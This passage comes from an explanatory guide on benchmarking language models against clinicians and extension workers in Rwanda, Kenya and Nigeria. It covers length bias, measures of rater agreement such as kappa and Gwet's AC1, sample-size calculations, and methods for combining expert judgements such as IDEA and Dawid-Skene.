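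On the English questions, Gemini-2-Flash averaged 4.56 across all criteria, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16, and Meditron-70B, an open medical model, 3.99. Gemini scored higher than the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average, and by 0.38 to 1.10 on each criterion. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but 3.38 for including all the important information. The nurses' scores were almost the same.

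The panel graded 105 of the questions in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's answers were unusable, and the other four models scored 0.15 points lower than in English, still above the clinicians. The gap between models and clinicians varied by topic. General practitioners did best on water, sanitation and hygiene (3.99), which was Gemini's weakest topic (4.32), but scored only 3.42 on family planning.

In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in Kenya, entirely in English. Nurses wrote the vignettes, 51 doctors answered them by hand, and six family physicians with 10 to 16 years' experience graded the answers to 507 of the vignettes. The models were GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, a small medical model from Google. In the table, 5 is always the best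 score, so a 5 for omissions means nothing critical was missing.

| Criterion | Clinicians' mean | Range of the five models' means |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Logical structure | 2.96 | 4.30–4.73 |
| Understanding of the question | 2.99 | 4.32–4.74 |
| Severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
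| Likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Clarity | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
| Irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Fit with local conditions | 4.33 | up to 4.86 |
| Demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The gaps are large, although the raters often disagreed about individual answers, with weighted kappa between −0.10 and 0.55. Before drawing the sample, Mwaniki and colleagues removed 231 poor or incomplete clinician answers, which if anything helped the clinicians.

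### How much of the gap is length?

The Kenyan clinicians' median answer was 100 words long. The models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A longer answer has room for more possible diagnoses, tests and warnings, and the clinicians got their lowest score for omissions.

Mwaniki and colleagues accept that length may have raised the models' completeness scores, but they reply that raters gave clinicians and models similar scores for irrelevant content. This is good evidence that the models weren't simply padding their answers. It doesn't rule out an effect of length, because relevant additions raise completeness scores. An answer can also be relevant throughout and still be too long for a nurse to read with a sick child in front of her.

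The differences between models suggest that scores depend on more than length. Gemini wrote nearly three times as much as DeepSeek-R1, yet the models' averages were usually within about half a point of each other, and o3 scored highest on most criteria. Perhaps longer answers are better up to a few hundred words, and further length adds little.

Raters may also mark short answers down on criteria unrelated to completeness. In Bologna and colleagues' experiment, the doctors' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when raters graded them whole, and 0.99 when they graded single sentences. GPT-4's score rose only from 0.92 to 0.98, and Llama's stayed at 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook elaboration for accuracy. Style probably mattered as well as length, since the doctors' answers averaged 106 tokens (words or parts of words), not far below GPT-4's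 124. Sentence grading can instead favor short answers, because an answer with fewer sentences has fewer chances to fail if one false sentence makes the whole answer count as incorrect.

The Rwandan scores contain a similar hint. Gemini beat the general practitioners by at least 0.38 points even on irrelevant content, a criterion that should favour short answers. The practitioners may have strayed from the question, but the raters may also have let a good overall impression of Gemini's answers influence their scores on every criterion, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. The panel graded all six answers to a question before moving on, so each clinician's brief answer appeared alongside five from models.

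Researchers who score answers with rubrics have measured the effect of length directly. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same 406 cases. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 characters. Some evaluators now subtract points for length. The formula for HealthBench Professional, a later version of HealthBench, appears in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026):

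adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

An answer of 4,400 characters therefore loses about 0.07, or 7 points out of 100. This makes long-winded models less competitive, but it penalizes a useful warning as much as filler of the same length. These figures can't be used to correct the Kenyan doctors' scores, because they come from automatic graders and yes/no rubrics, and because Zhao and colleagues' texts were in Chinese, where a character carries far more information than an English letter.

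### Different tasks and different people

The Kenyan clinicians and the models also had different instructions. The clinicians were to answer as if advising a frontline nurse, and could assume she knew her job. Mwaniki and colleagues told each model to act as "a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya", tailor its advice to a community nurse and draw on local guidelines. The grading criteria, which the clinicians had not seen, included agreement with guidelines and fit with local conditions.

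Mwaniki and colleagues reply that they never meant the two tasks to be equivalent. They wanted to compare the practical advice a nurse gets now with the best a model can produce, and they warn against reading the result as a case for replacing staff. That aim is reasonable, but it means the scores can't show whether a model knows more medicine than a Kenyan doctor, because a doctor asked to write like a professor would also have written more.

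They also suggest that some low scores may reflect sensible decisions about cost and available drugs. This is possible, but the raters were experienced Kenyan physicians who scored such matters under a separate criterion. On that criterion, they gave o3 4.86 and the clinicians 4.33.

More than half of the Kenyan clinicians had less than a year's experience. Mwaniki and colleagues chose them because junior doctors often supervise nurses in Kenya's public clinics. The comparison therefore fairly represents the supervision nurses have, but it provides little evidence of how experienced local doctors would perform. The gap was smaller in Rwanda, where general practitioners had two to five years' experience and nurses at least five, but the panels and models also differed.

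The raters could probably often tell who had written each answer. Mwaniki and colleagues hid the source but concede that length and structure may have given it away. Recognising a model's answer may make a rater harsher or more generous, and the scores don't show which.

The models probably gave more complete advice than the clinicians, since the gap in omissions is large in Kenya and also appears in Rwanda. Their lead on accuracy is less certain, because whole-answer grading could account for a good part of it.

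### Two Nigerian studies of older models

The same difficulties affected two studies of early versions of ChatGPT, which are now mainly of historical interest. For *Evaluating responses by ChatGPT to farmers' questions on irrigated lowland rice cultivation*, Ibrahim, Senthilkumar and Saito (2024) collected 32 questions from 107 rice farmers in Kano State in 2023. ChatGPT and six extension workers, three of whom used reference materials, answered the questions. Four local rice experts scored the answers for quality and local relevance on a five-point scale.

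ChatGPT's answers scored 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for extension workers without materials and 3.3 for those with them. ChatGPT's answers also averaged 335 words, while the extension workers' averaged 10. Ibrahim and colleagues deleted phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", but ChatGPT's answer was still easy to spot because it was the only long one among the seven that raters saw.

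Some answers also contained serious local errors that the average score didn't reflect. ChatGPT recommended 80 to 120 kg of seed per hectare for transplanted rice, while an extension worker recommended 35 to 40 kg. A farmer who followed ChatGPT would have bought two to three times as much seed as needed, yet the answer scored 2.5, halfway between "poor" and "acceptable". ChatGPT also gave November and December as the time for dry-season planting, while the local advice was late January to mid-February. Checking each fact separately would have caught both errors. Ibrahim and colleagues advised against letting farmers use ChatGPT directly and suggested that it draft answers for extension workers to correct.

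In March 2024, Munnee, Malumi and colleagues asked twelve doctors, twelve nurses and twelve community health extension workers in Lagos to answer 15 questions from women, first without ChatGPT-3.5 and then with it (*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, 2026). Four clinicians rated the answers written with ChatGPT higher on every criterion. Median completeness rose from 3 to 4, while median accuracy was 4 both times. The answers written with ChatGPT were also 60% longer, and the workers had already thought about each question once before writing them.

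Munnee and colleagues also had eight women without clinical training choose between the answers in 128 pairs. The women trusted the ChatGPT-assisted answer more in 60% of their choices and found it more caring and easier to understand in 58% each, though the result for caring could have been due to chance. The preference was strongest for answers by community health extension workers, at 70% to 75%, and weak or absent for those by nurses. The assisted answers nevertheless scored as harder to read on a standard readability formula. The women were all fluent in English, and six of the eight had degrees, so they may have coped with long sentences better than many patients would.

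### A length-matched comparison

Clinicians elsewhere also write briefly; the experts who answered questions for *WHBench* averaged 94 words. A fairer comparison would therefore vary the length and the author separately. For example, the evaluator could collect four answers to each of 200 vignettes, with clinicians and a model each providing one of about 100 words and one of about 400. AdapAlpaca, a general test described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), already compares a model's answer with a reference answer of similar length.

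The evaluator would also need to remove the other differences:

- Clinicians and models get the same instruction, to advise a nurse calling from a rural clinic, and the same guidelines.
- Half of the clinicians have less than a year's experience and half have more than five years'.
- An editor turns every answer into plain paragraphs, without headings or bullet points.
- Each rater sees only one of the four answers to a question, and guesses afterwards whether a person or a model wrote it.
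- Raters grade correctness by sentence, and relevance and omissions for the whole answer.

Suppose the average scores for omissions were these (the numbers are invented):

| | About 100 words | About 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Model | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The gap between the clinicians' short answers and the model's long ones, which is in effect what the Kenyan study compared, is 1.9 points. The gap is 0.9 when both answers are short and 0.7 when both are long, so length would explain more than half of the 1.9-point gap.

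The evaluator could also add filler to some answers and cut useful content from others, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) does to test language models that act as graders. Raters are rewarding length if they score the padded answers higher, and noticing what is missing if they mark down the shortened ones. Some of the raters should be nurses, who can judge what length of answer they could use while a patient waits.

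A cheaper first step would be for a new panel to regrade the existing answers from Rwanda for correctness, one sentence at a time. Rutunda and colleagues have published those answers, along with the questions and individual scores.

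## Measuring disagreement between raters

Two family physicians scored each answer in the Kenyan study, and they often disagreed. The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of answers to which both raters gave the same score. It can mislead, because two raters who approve of nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Correcting for chance

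Suppose two raters each accept or reject 100 answers. Both accept 90, and each rejects five that the other accepts, so there is no answer that both reject. Their percent agreement is 90%. *Cohen's kappa* compares this with the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each rater accepts 95% of the answers, and the two agree on 90% of them. If they judged at random at these rates, both would accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of answers and both would reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means the raters agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) use the same percentages in *Rating Roulette* to argue that 90% agreement can be a poor result.

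Kappa also depends on the proportion of answers the raters accept. If they had both accepted 45 answers, both rejected 45 and disagreed on the other ten, with each accepting five of those, they would still agree on 90%. But chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.80. Statisticians call high agreement with a low kappa the *kappa paradox*. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), pairs of clinicians in Thailand diagnosed personality disorders. One pair agreed on whether seven of eight patients had avoidant personality disorder, but their kappa was 0.

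*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. The statistician Kilem Gwet reasoned that raters agree by luck only when they are unsure and guess. For yes/no verdicts his estimate is:

chance agreement = 2 × q × (1 − q)

Here q is the average share of answers that the two raters accept. In the example q is 0.95, so chance agreement is 9.5% and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 50%, which is why AC1 stays close to percent agreement when nearly all verdicts are the same.

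Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, recommend reporting AC1 instead of kappa, or at least beside it. That is reasonable for measuring how often two raters reach the same verdict. But the AC1 of 0.89 overstates their agreement about bad advice, because the raters rejected ten answers between them and never rejected the same one. The evaluator should publish the four counts (both accept, both reject, and each kind of split) along with either statistic.

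### Scores on a scale

On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as seriously as a 1 against a 5. *Quadratic-weighted kappa* squares the gap between the two scores, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

Weighting can change kappa considerably. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), a study of software that searches engineering documents, two people graded the same 324 items for relevance from 0 to 2. They agreed on 72.8% of the items, with an unweighted kappa of 0.36 and a weighted kappa of 0.52.

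*Krippendorff's alpha* also divides observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1, but it works for any number of raters. The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters and random error. The table adapts the advice on choosing between these measures in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025).

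| Measure | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | As a plain description, next to a measure that corrects for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters and separate categories, with a fair number of answers in each |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Two raters and an ordered scale |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more raters and any kind of scale, even if some scores are missing |
| ICC | Several raters and numerical scores |
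| Gwet's AC1 | Categories, when nearly all answers fall into one of them |

### The Kenyan and Rwandan figures

Mwaniki and colleagues calculated weighted kappa for each of their eleven criteria. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the clinicians' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models' answers.

Most of the models' scores were 4 or 5. On fit with local conditions, for instance, o3 averaged 4.86 with a standard deviation of 0.39. When scores cluster like this, kappa can be low even if raters nearly agree. In the example above, if "accept" stands for a 5 and "reject" for a 4, weighted kappa is about −0.05, even though the average score is 4.95 and the raters are never more than one point apart. So the low Kenyan values do not show that the physicians disagreed sharply about the models' answers.

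The kappa values show that the physicians seldom identified the same answers as weaker. A low score from one rater is therefore poor evidence that a particular answer is bad, which matters if the evaluator is looking for the few dangerous ones. Bunched scores also explain less of the disagreement over the clinicians' answers. On most criteria, those answers averaged well below 5, which left plenty of room for agreement, but the highest kappa was only 0.55.

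Low kappa does not invalidate the large gap between clinicians and models either, because one rater's random errors largely average out over 507 vignettes and the gap in accuracy was about 1.5 points or more. Averaging does not remove a bias that both raters share, and kappa cannot detect it. If both physicians mark down short answers, for example, they agree with each other but both score those answers too low.

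The Kenyan raters met to discuss scores that differed by more than one point. Mwaniki and colleagues do not say whether they calculated kappa before or after these meetings. If they calculated it after, the physicians' independent agreement was probably even lower.

In a study in Rwanda, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) report an average weighted kappa of 0.32 between pairs of clinicians and an alpha of 0.55 for all six. The team calculated these figures after the raters had discussed every gap of more than one point, and after removing 18 of the 524 questions because the raters could not settle their differences on them. The team did not track how scores changed in discussion, although saving the first scores would have taken little effort, so the figures do not show how far the raters agreed on their own.

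### Agreement in well-resourced settings

Low agreement is also common in rich countries. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert had 31 clinicians in Belgium answer yes/no questions about 30 summaries of hospital letters. Kappa between pairs ranged from 0.07 to 0.56, with a median of 0.36. The range for the Kenyan clinicians' answers was almost the same.

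In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, a study from a German university hospital, Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to rate chatbots' replies to 15 questions about emergency care. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was between −0.18 and 0.05. Agreement was unusually low partly because each rating covered three chatbots' replies together, which left few differences for raters to agree about.

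Clinicians also disagree about patients and tissue samples. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) cite a concordance of 75% among pathologists who examined breast biopsies, and 48% for borderline samples. In trials of the American diagnostic manual for psychiatry, kappa for major depression was 0.28.

Geijer and colleagues warn against comparing kappas from different studies because the value depends so much on the data. These figures are therefore no basis for ranking Kenyan physicians against Belgian ones, or for concluding that local raters in Kenya and Rwanda are unusually unreliable.

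Verbal labels for kappa don't help here because they are inconsistent. A kappa of 0.36 is "fair" on the widely used Landis and Koch scale and "poor" on Fleiss's. Deschepper and colleagues call it "moderate" in their summary and "generally low" in their results. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary.

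### Why raters disagree

Suppose a model tells a community health worker to let a feverish child sleep at home and to check on her in the morning. One rater gives the answer 4 for safety and another gives it 2. There are at least five possible reasons:

- One rater was tired and missed the child's age.
- The criterion was unclear, so one rater scored the most likely outcome and the other scored the worst.
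- One rater knows of a danger sign that the other has never learned.
- One works across the road from a hospital, and the other works three hours from the nearest one.
- Both put the chance of serious illness at one in a hundred, but only one thinks this justifies a journey at night.

The two scores look the same in every case, so the evaluator needs other evidence to tell the causes apart.

**Carelessness.** Raters can often recognise their own slips. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), people judged whether one sentence followed from another, gave their reasons, and later checked their own work. They found errors in 188 of 500 items. The evaluator can also add a few answers with obvious mistakes and see who misses them. In the Belgian study, one clinician agreed with the others much less than they agreed among themselves. Deschepper and colleagues suggest that the lower agreement may partly be explained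 by that clinician starting and finishing late.

**Unclear criteria** tend to produce disagreement on one item across many raters. The Belgian clinicians agreed least about medication, partly because they interpreted the instruction "show temporary medication" differently. If agreement rises after the evaluator rewrites the criterion, the wording was a cause of the disagreement.

Physicians also disagree more when a question is incomplete. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 yes/no verdicts by 186 physicians on model answers in HealthBench and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall. In a subset that other physicians had sorted by type of uncertainty, they disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Incomplete or ambiguous questions therefore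 seem to divide physicians more than medical uncertainty does, although these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Two raters may disagree because they know different things. To test this, the evaluator can show both raters the relevant guideline or trial. If one of them then changes the score and can say why, the cause was probably a gap in knowledge.

Raters may disagree because local practice differs, in which case neither has made a mistake and a guideline may not settle the matter. A sign of this is that raters from the same district or type of clinic agree with each other but not with those from elsewhere.

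At Digital Green, two reviewers independently score a fifth of the answers. Singh and colleagues found that the reviewers agreed on more than 90% of dosages and application rates, but less often on advice that depends on practice, such as whether to use organic or chemical treatment and when to act under local conditions. Singh and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to legitimate differences between regions and methods. That is plausible, but some of the variation could be error. The 90% is also not corrected for chance. If nearly all the doses were right, two inattentive reviewers would have agreed on most of them too.

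**Different values about risk.** The evaluator can ask each rater how likely serious illness is, and how likely it would have to be before they sent the child to hospital. If the raters agree on the first question but not the second, more medical training will not resolve their disagreement. Asking this about every answer would take too long, but the evaluator can ask it about a sample of the disputed ones.

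Little of the disagreement in the HealthBench data came from a few harsh raters. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. Leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The remaining 81.8% of the variation combines how particular physicians responded to particular cases with random slips. Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice.

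### Whether raters agree with themselves

People often change their judgment when they assess the same case again. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. When they had first diagnosed a sample as atypia, a borderline condition, they repeated that diagnosis only 53% of the time. Disagreement between two pathologists about such a sample is therefore weak evidence that their training differs, since either might well give a different diagnosis on a second look.

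In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people gave numerical ratings to ambiguous pictures and rated some of them again five months later. Their old and new ratings correlated at 0.79, compared with about 0.67 between different people. If everyone had held the same views and differed only because they rated inconsistently, the correlation between people should also have been about 0.79. On these figures, much of the disagreement came from each person's own inconsistency, and a smaller part from real differences between people.

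Haldar and Hockenmaier note that existing benchmarks for generated text have no data on whether human raters give the same score when they rate the same text twice. The published methods of the Kenyan and Rwandan studies do not include repeat ratings either. Digital Green does check for consistency. A tenth of its review queue consists of answers that reviewers have already scored, so the team can notice if the reviewers' standards drift. A medical panel could do the same by having each rater rescore 50 answers, mixed in with new ones, a few weeks later.

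### How many raters

When raters' errors are independent, averaging their scores cancels out part of the error. The *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability of the average:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of a single rater. Weighted kappa can serve as a rough estimate of r.

| Reliability of one rater | Average of 2 raters | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Raters needed to reach 0.8 |
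|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4 |

With a kappa of around 0.3, as in Rwanda, an evaluator would need about ten raters per answer to say with much confidence which individual answers are better. Few projects could pay for that. A cheaper plan is to have one or two raters read every answer and send only those that either finds unsafe to a larger group.

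The Spearman-Brown formula also helps to explain an odd result from Belgium. Deschepper and colleagues report an ICC of 0.945 alongside the median kappa of 0.36. They attribute the contrast partly to the high share of "yes" answers. But an ICC can describe either a single rater or the average of the whole panel, and Spearman-Brown with r = 0.36 and 31 raters gives 0.946. If theirs is the ICC of the average, the two figures are compatible. It would be a serious mistake to take 0.945 to mean that any one of these clinicians was highly reliable.

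### How many questions

To find out which of two models is better on average, extra questions usually help more than extra raters. Suppose both models answer the same questions and k raters score both answers to each one. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points, at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs approximately:

number of questions = 7.85 × (V + 2E ÷ k) ÷ d²

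V is the variance, from question to question, of the true difference between the models. E is the variance of the error in one rater's score, so it is larger when raters agree less. If V is 0.25, E is 0.49 and the true difference is 0.2 points (the numbers are invented), the requirements are:

| Raters per answer | Questions | Scores for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 242 | 242 |
| 2 | 146 | 292 |
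| 5 | 88 | 440 |

Using one rater per answer requires the fewest scores in total. Smaller differences take many more questions to detect, and for a difference of 0.1 points the evaluator would need almost 1,000 questions with one rater each. Two raters still need to score some of the same answers, because otherwise the evaluator can't estimate E.

The calculation assumes that errors are random. If a single rater who likes long answers grades all 242 questions, the result will favour the wordier model, and adding more questions will not correct this. Dividing the questions among several raters reduces the risk, unless they all share the preference.

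When reliability is low because every answer scores 4 or 5, adding raters is also a poor remedy. At a reliability of 0.1, the evaluator could recruit 36 raters for each answer, but it would be cheaper to write harder questions that make the models' answers differ enough for two raters to notice.

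## Turning conflicting judgements into one standard

When one rater gives an answer 2 for safety and another gives it 4, the evaluator still needs one score to compare models. The rule for combining the ratings can change which answers count as good, even though it may take up only a sentence in a paper's methods.

### Rules used in practice

In Rwanda, Rutunda and colleagues divided the panel into two groups, each with two evaluators and a supervisor. The evaluators scored alone, then discussed any gap of more than one point. The team dropped the 18 questions, out of 524, on which such a gap remained.

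Dropping those 18 questions hardly affects the averages. Even if a model's answers to them deserved a full point less than its other answers, including them would have lowered its mean by only about 0.03. But two experienced local doctors couldn't settle these questions after discussing them, so they are probably among the hardest in the set, and a health worker who asked one would still need a reply. An evaluator looking for dangerous advice should read them first.

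The Kenyan physicians also met to discuss scores that differed by more than one point, and a third panel member set the score if they couldn't agree. When two scores differed by exactly one point, Mwaniki and colleagues kept the lower one. This is cautious, but it lowers the average most where raters often differ by a point. Suppose raters differed by one point on half of the clinicians' answers and 30% of a model's (the numbers are invented). Compared with averaging the two scores, the rule would take 0.25 points off the clinicians' mean and 0.15 off the model's, which adds 0.1 to the gap between them. That is far too little to explain a gap of about 1.5 points in accuracy, but it could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

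Averaging works well when experts differ slightly, but when they differ widely it can produce a standard that none of them holds. If one agronomist tells the Embu farmer to plant beans in mid-February and another says mid-March, the average is about 1 March, which neither recommended. Similarly, safety ratings of 1 and 5 average to 3, and the evaluator no longer sees that one rater thought the answer dangerous.

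*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) points out that majority voting assumes all raters are equally reliable. A pharmacist who knows that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy will lose the vote to two colleagues who don't know this.

The evaluator can also defer to a senior expert. According to Singh and colleagues, a senior agronomist at Digital Green settles disputes between reviewers, including those about conflicting regional practices. This is quick and consistent, but it makes one person's blind spots part of the standard.

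Seniority is also a weak guide to accuracy. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) describes six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. Participants predicted how well they and their colleagues would do, then estimated five to ten quantities that the researchers could check. They largely agreed about who the best experts were, sometimes after introductions of only a minute, but the correlation between status and accuracy was weak and never statistically significant. After discussion, higher-status people were slightly more accurate in most workshops, so rank may help a little. Even then, the group's average estimate was about as accurate as that of its best-regarded member, or more so. The workshops tested only numerical estimates, however, and a senior agronomist may be better at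 choosing a treatment than at estimating a figure.

### Revising in private

In a *Delphi* study, experts answer separately, a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over one or more further rounds. A junior nurse can therefore disagree with a consultant without doing so face to face. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* criticises Delphi for "forcing agreement". A coordinator can reduce that risk by fixing the number of rounds in advance and reporting any remaining disagreement.

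The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a version of Delphi that doesn't aim for consensus. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it to plan trials of treatments for rare diseases, and recommends 10 to 20 experts. A panel could also use it to judge the advice to let a feverish child sleep at home. The facilitator might ask how many of 100 such children would be seriously ill by morning.

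1. **Investigate.** Each clinician privately writes down the lowest plausible number, the highest, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the truth lies in that range.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows all the estimates without names and asks why they differ. Perhaps some clinicians assumed that the child had tested negative for malaria.
3. **Estimate.** Everyone answers again in private.
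4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second answers, for example by averaging them.

Hiding names makes it harder to defer to rank, but people can still hear who is speaking in the discussion. Jiang and colleagues therefore want the facilitator to stop dominant personalities from taking over.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on predictions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish numbers and water temperature. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and later compared the predictions with the measurements. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. In the second round, six of the eight groups beat three quarters of the individuals. Combining the estimates of all 58 people who finished was no better than combining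 those of groups of five to nine. The study had no control group that revised its estimates without seeing anyone else's, so some of the improvement may have come just from thinking again.

The Rwandan team could have come close to IDEA by having both evaluators score the answers again, separately, after each meeting. The 18 disputed questions could then have stayed in the data, with the disagreement recorded.

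### Weighting raters by their error rates

An evaluator can give more weight to the verdicts of more reliable raters. Suppose half of a model's answers are harmful, and three raters judge one answer. Rater A, who is right 90% of the time, calls it safe. Raters B and C, who are each right 60% of the time, call it harmful. Under a majority vote, the answer would count as harmful.

The weighted calculation asks how likely these three verdicts would be in each case:

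| Verdict | Chance if the answer is harmful | Chance if the answer is safe |
|---|---|---|
| A says "safe" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B says "harmful" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C says "harmful" | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| All three (multiplied) | 0.036 | 0.144 |

Because harmful and safe answers are equally common, the probability of harm is 0.036 ÷ (0.036 + 0.144), or 20%. The answer is probably safe, but a 20% chance of harm may be too high for advice about a sick child. The evaluator has to decide separately how much risk is acceptable.

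The calculation requires each rater's error rates. If the evaluator has some answers whose correct verdict is known, the errors can simply be counted. *Dawid and Skene's model*, which dates from 1979, estimates the error rates when there are no such answers:

1. Start with a provisional verdict on every answer, such as the majority's.
2. Treat these verdicts as correct. Count how often each rater calls a harmful answer safe and a safe answer harmful, and work out what share of all answers is harmful.
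3. Use these figures to calculate the probability that each answer is harmful, as in the table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing. An answer with a 20% probability of harm now counts as one fifth harmful and four fifths safe.

The formula for step 3 is:

probability of harm = p × H ÷ (p × H + (1 − p) × S)

Here p is the share of answers that are harmful, and H and S are the products of the chances for a harmful and a safe answer, respectively. The model keeps the two kinds of error separate, which makes it possible to identify a rater who approves nearly everything.

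*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's model with majority voting in a simulation of 12 raters. Five were experts, five were mediocre, and two were right no more than half the time. The model recovered the correct label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than the majority vote. Without the two worst raters, the advantage fell to 3 to 3.5 points. It would probably be smaller still for a panel as uniformly experienced as Kenya's.

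The model also needs more than two raters per answer, or some outside information. With yes/no verdicts from two raters, there are five unknowns (two error rates for each rater, and the share of harmful answers) but only three independent proportions from which to estimate them. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had this problem with two automatic classifiers and used 400 human labels to anchor the estimates. The Kenyan and Rwandan teams, with two scores per answer, would have needed something similar.

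Another weakness is that the basic model gives each rater the same error rates on every topic, although a nurse may be excellent on vaccines and unsure about rare drugs. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which also estimates how difficult each item is but still gives each rater only one level of ability.

### When raters share a mistake

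Multiplying the chances is valid only if the raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose B and C took the same course and C always repeats B's verdict. C then adds no information, and the probability of harm is 14%, not 20%.

The error grows with the number of raters. If six raters who are each right 60% of the time call the answer harmful and A calls it safe, the formula gives a 56% probability of harm. But if all six are repeating the same lesson, the correct figure is still 14%.

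Shared mistakes do more damage when the raters' error rates are unknown, because Dawid and Skene's model then treats agreement as a sign of reliability. Suppose five of six raters learned a dose that has since changed, and the sixth has read the new guideline. The model starts from the majority's wrong verdict, counts the sixth rater's correct verdicts as errors, and gives her less weight in the next round. It can end up assigning a very high probability to the old dose being correct.

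In a country with few medical schools, many available raters may have had the same teachers. A pharmacist, or a doctor who trained elsewhere, would then add more to the panel than another graduate of the same school.

The evaluator can also include answers whose correct verdict is already known. *VGGSounder* (2025), a project on labelling video and sound, keeps the labels of a trusted set of items fixed and uses them to set each annotator's starting error rates. For drug doses, the trusted verdicts should come from the current guideline or product label, because people with the same training as the annotators may make the same mistake.

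### Inferring a group's shared answer

Anthropologists often ask people about local beliefs without knowing the answers or who is well informed. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement. Their method, *cultural consensus theory*, assumes that people who don't know the group's answer to a question guess. Two people who both know it always match, and otherwise they match half of the time on yes/no questions. Therefore:

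2 × (share of matching answers) − 1 = first person's competence × second person's competence

*Competence* is the share of the group's answers that a person knows. If nurse A matches nurse B on 86% of questions and nurse C on 72.5%, and nurse B matches nurse C on 70%, the products of each pair's competences are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40, respectively. The only competences that fit are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C. A's answers then get the most weight in estimating what the group believes.

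With more people, the numbers don't fit exactly, so software looks for the closest fit. It also tests whether the group shares one set of answers. By convention, a single set should account for at least three times as much of the agreement as the next most important pattern. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* treats a lower ratio as a sign that the group has more than one "correct" answer. Evaluators could use this test before combining a panel's judgements into one standard.

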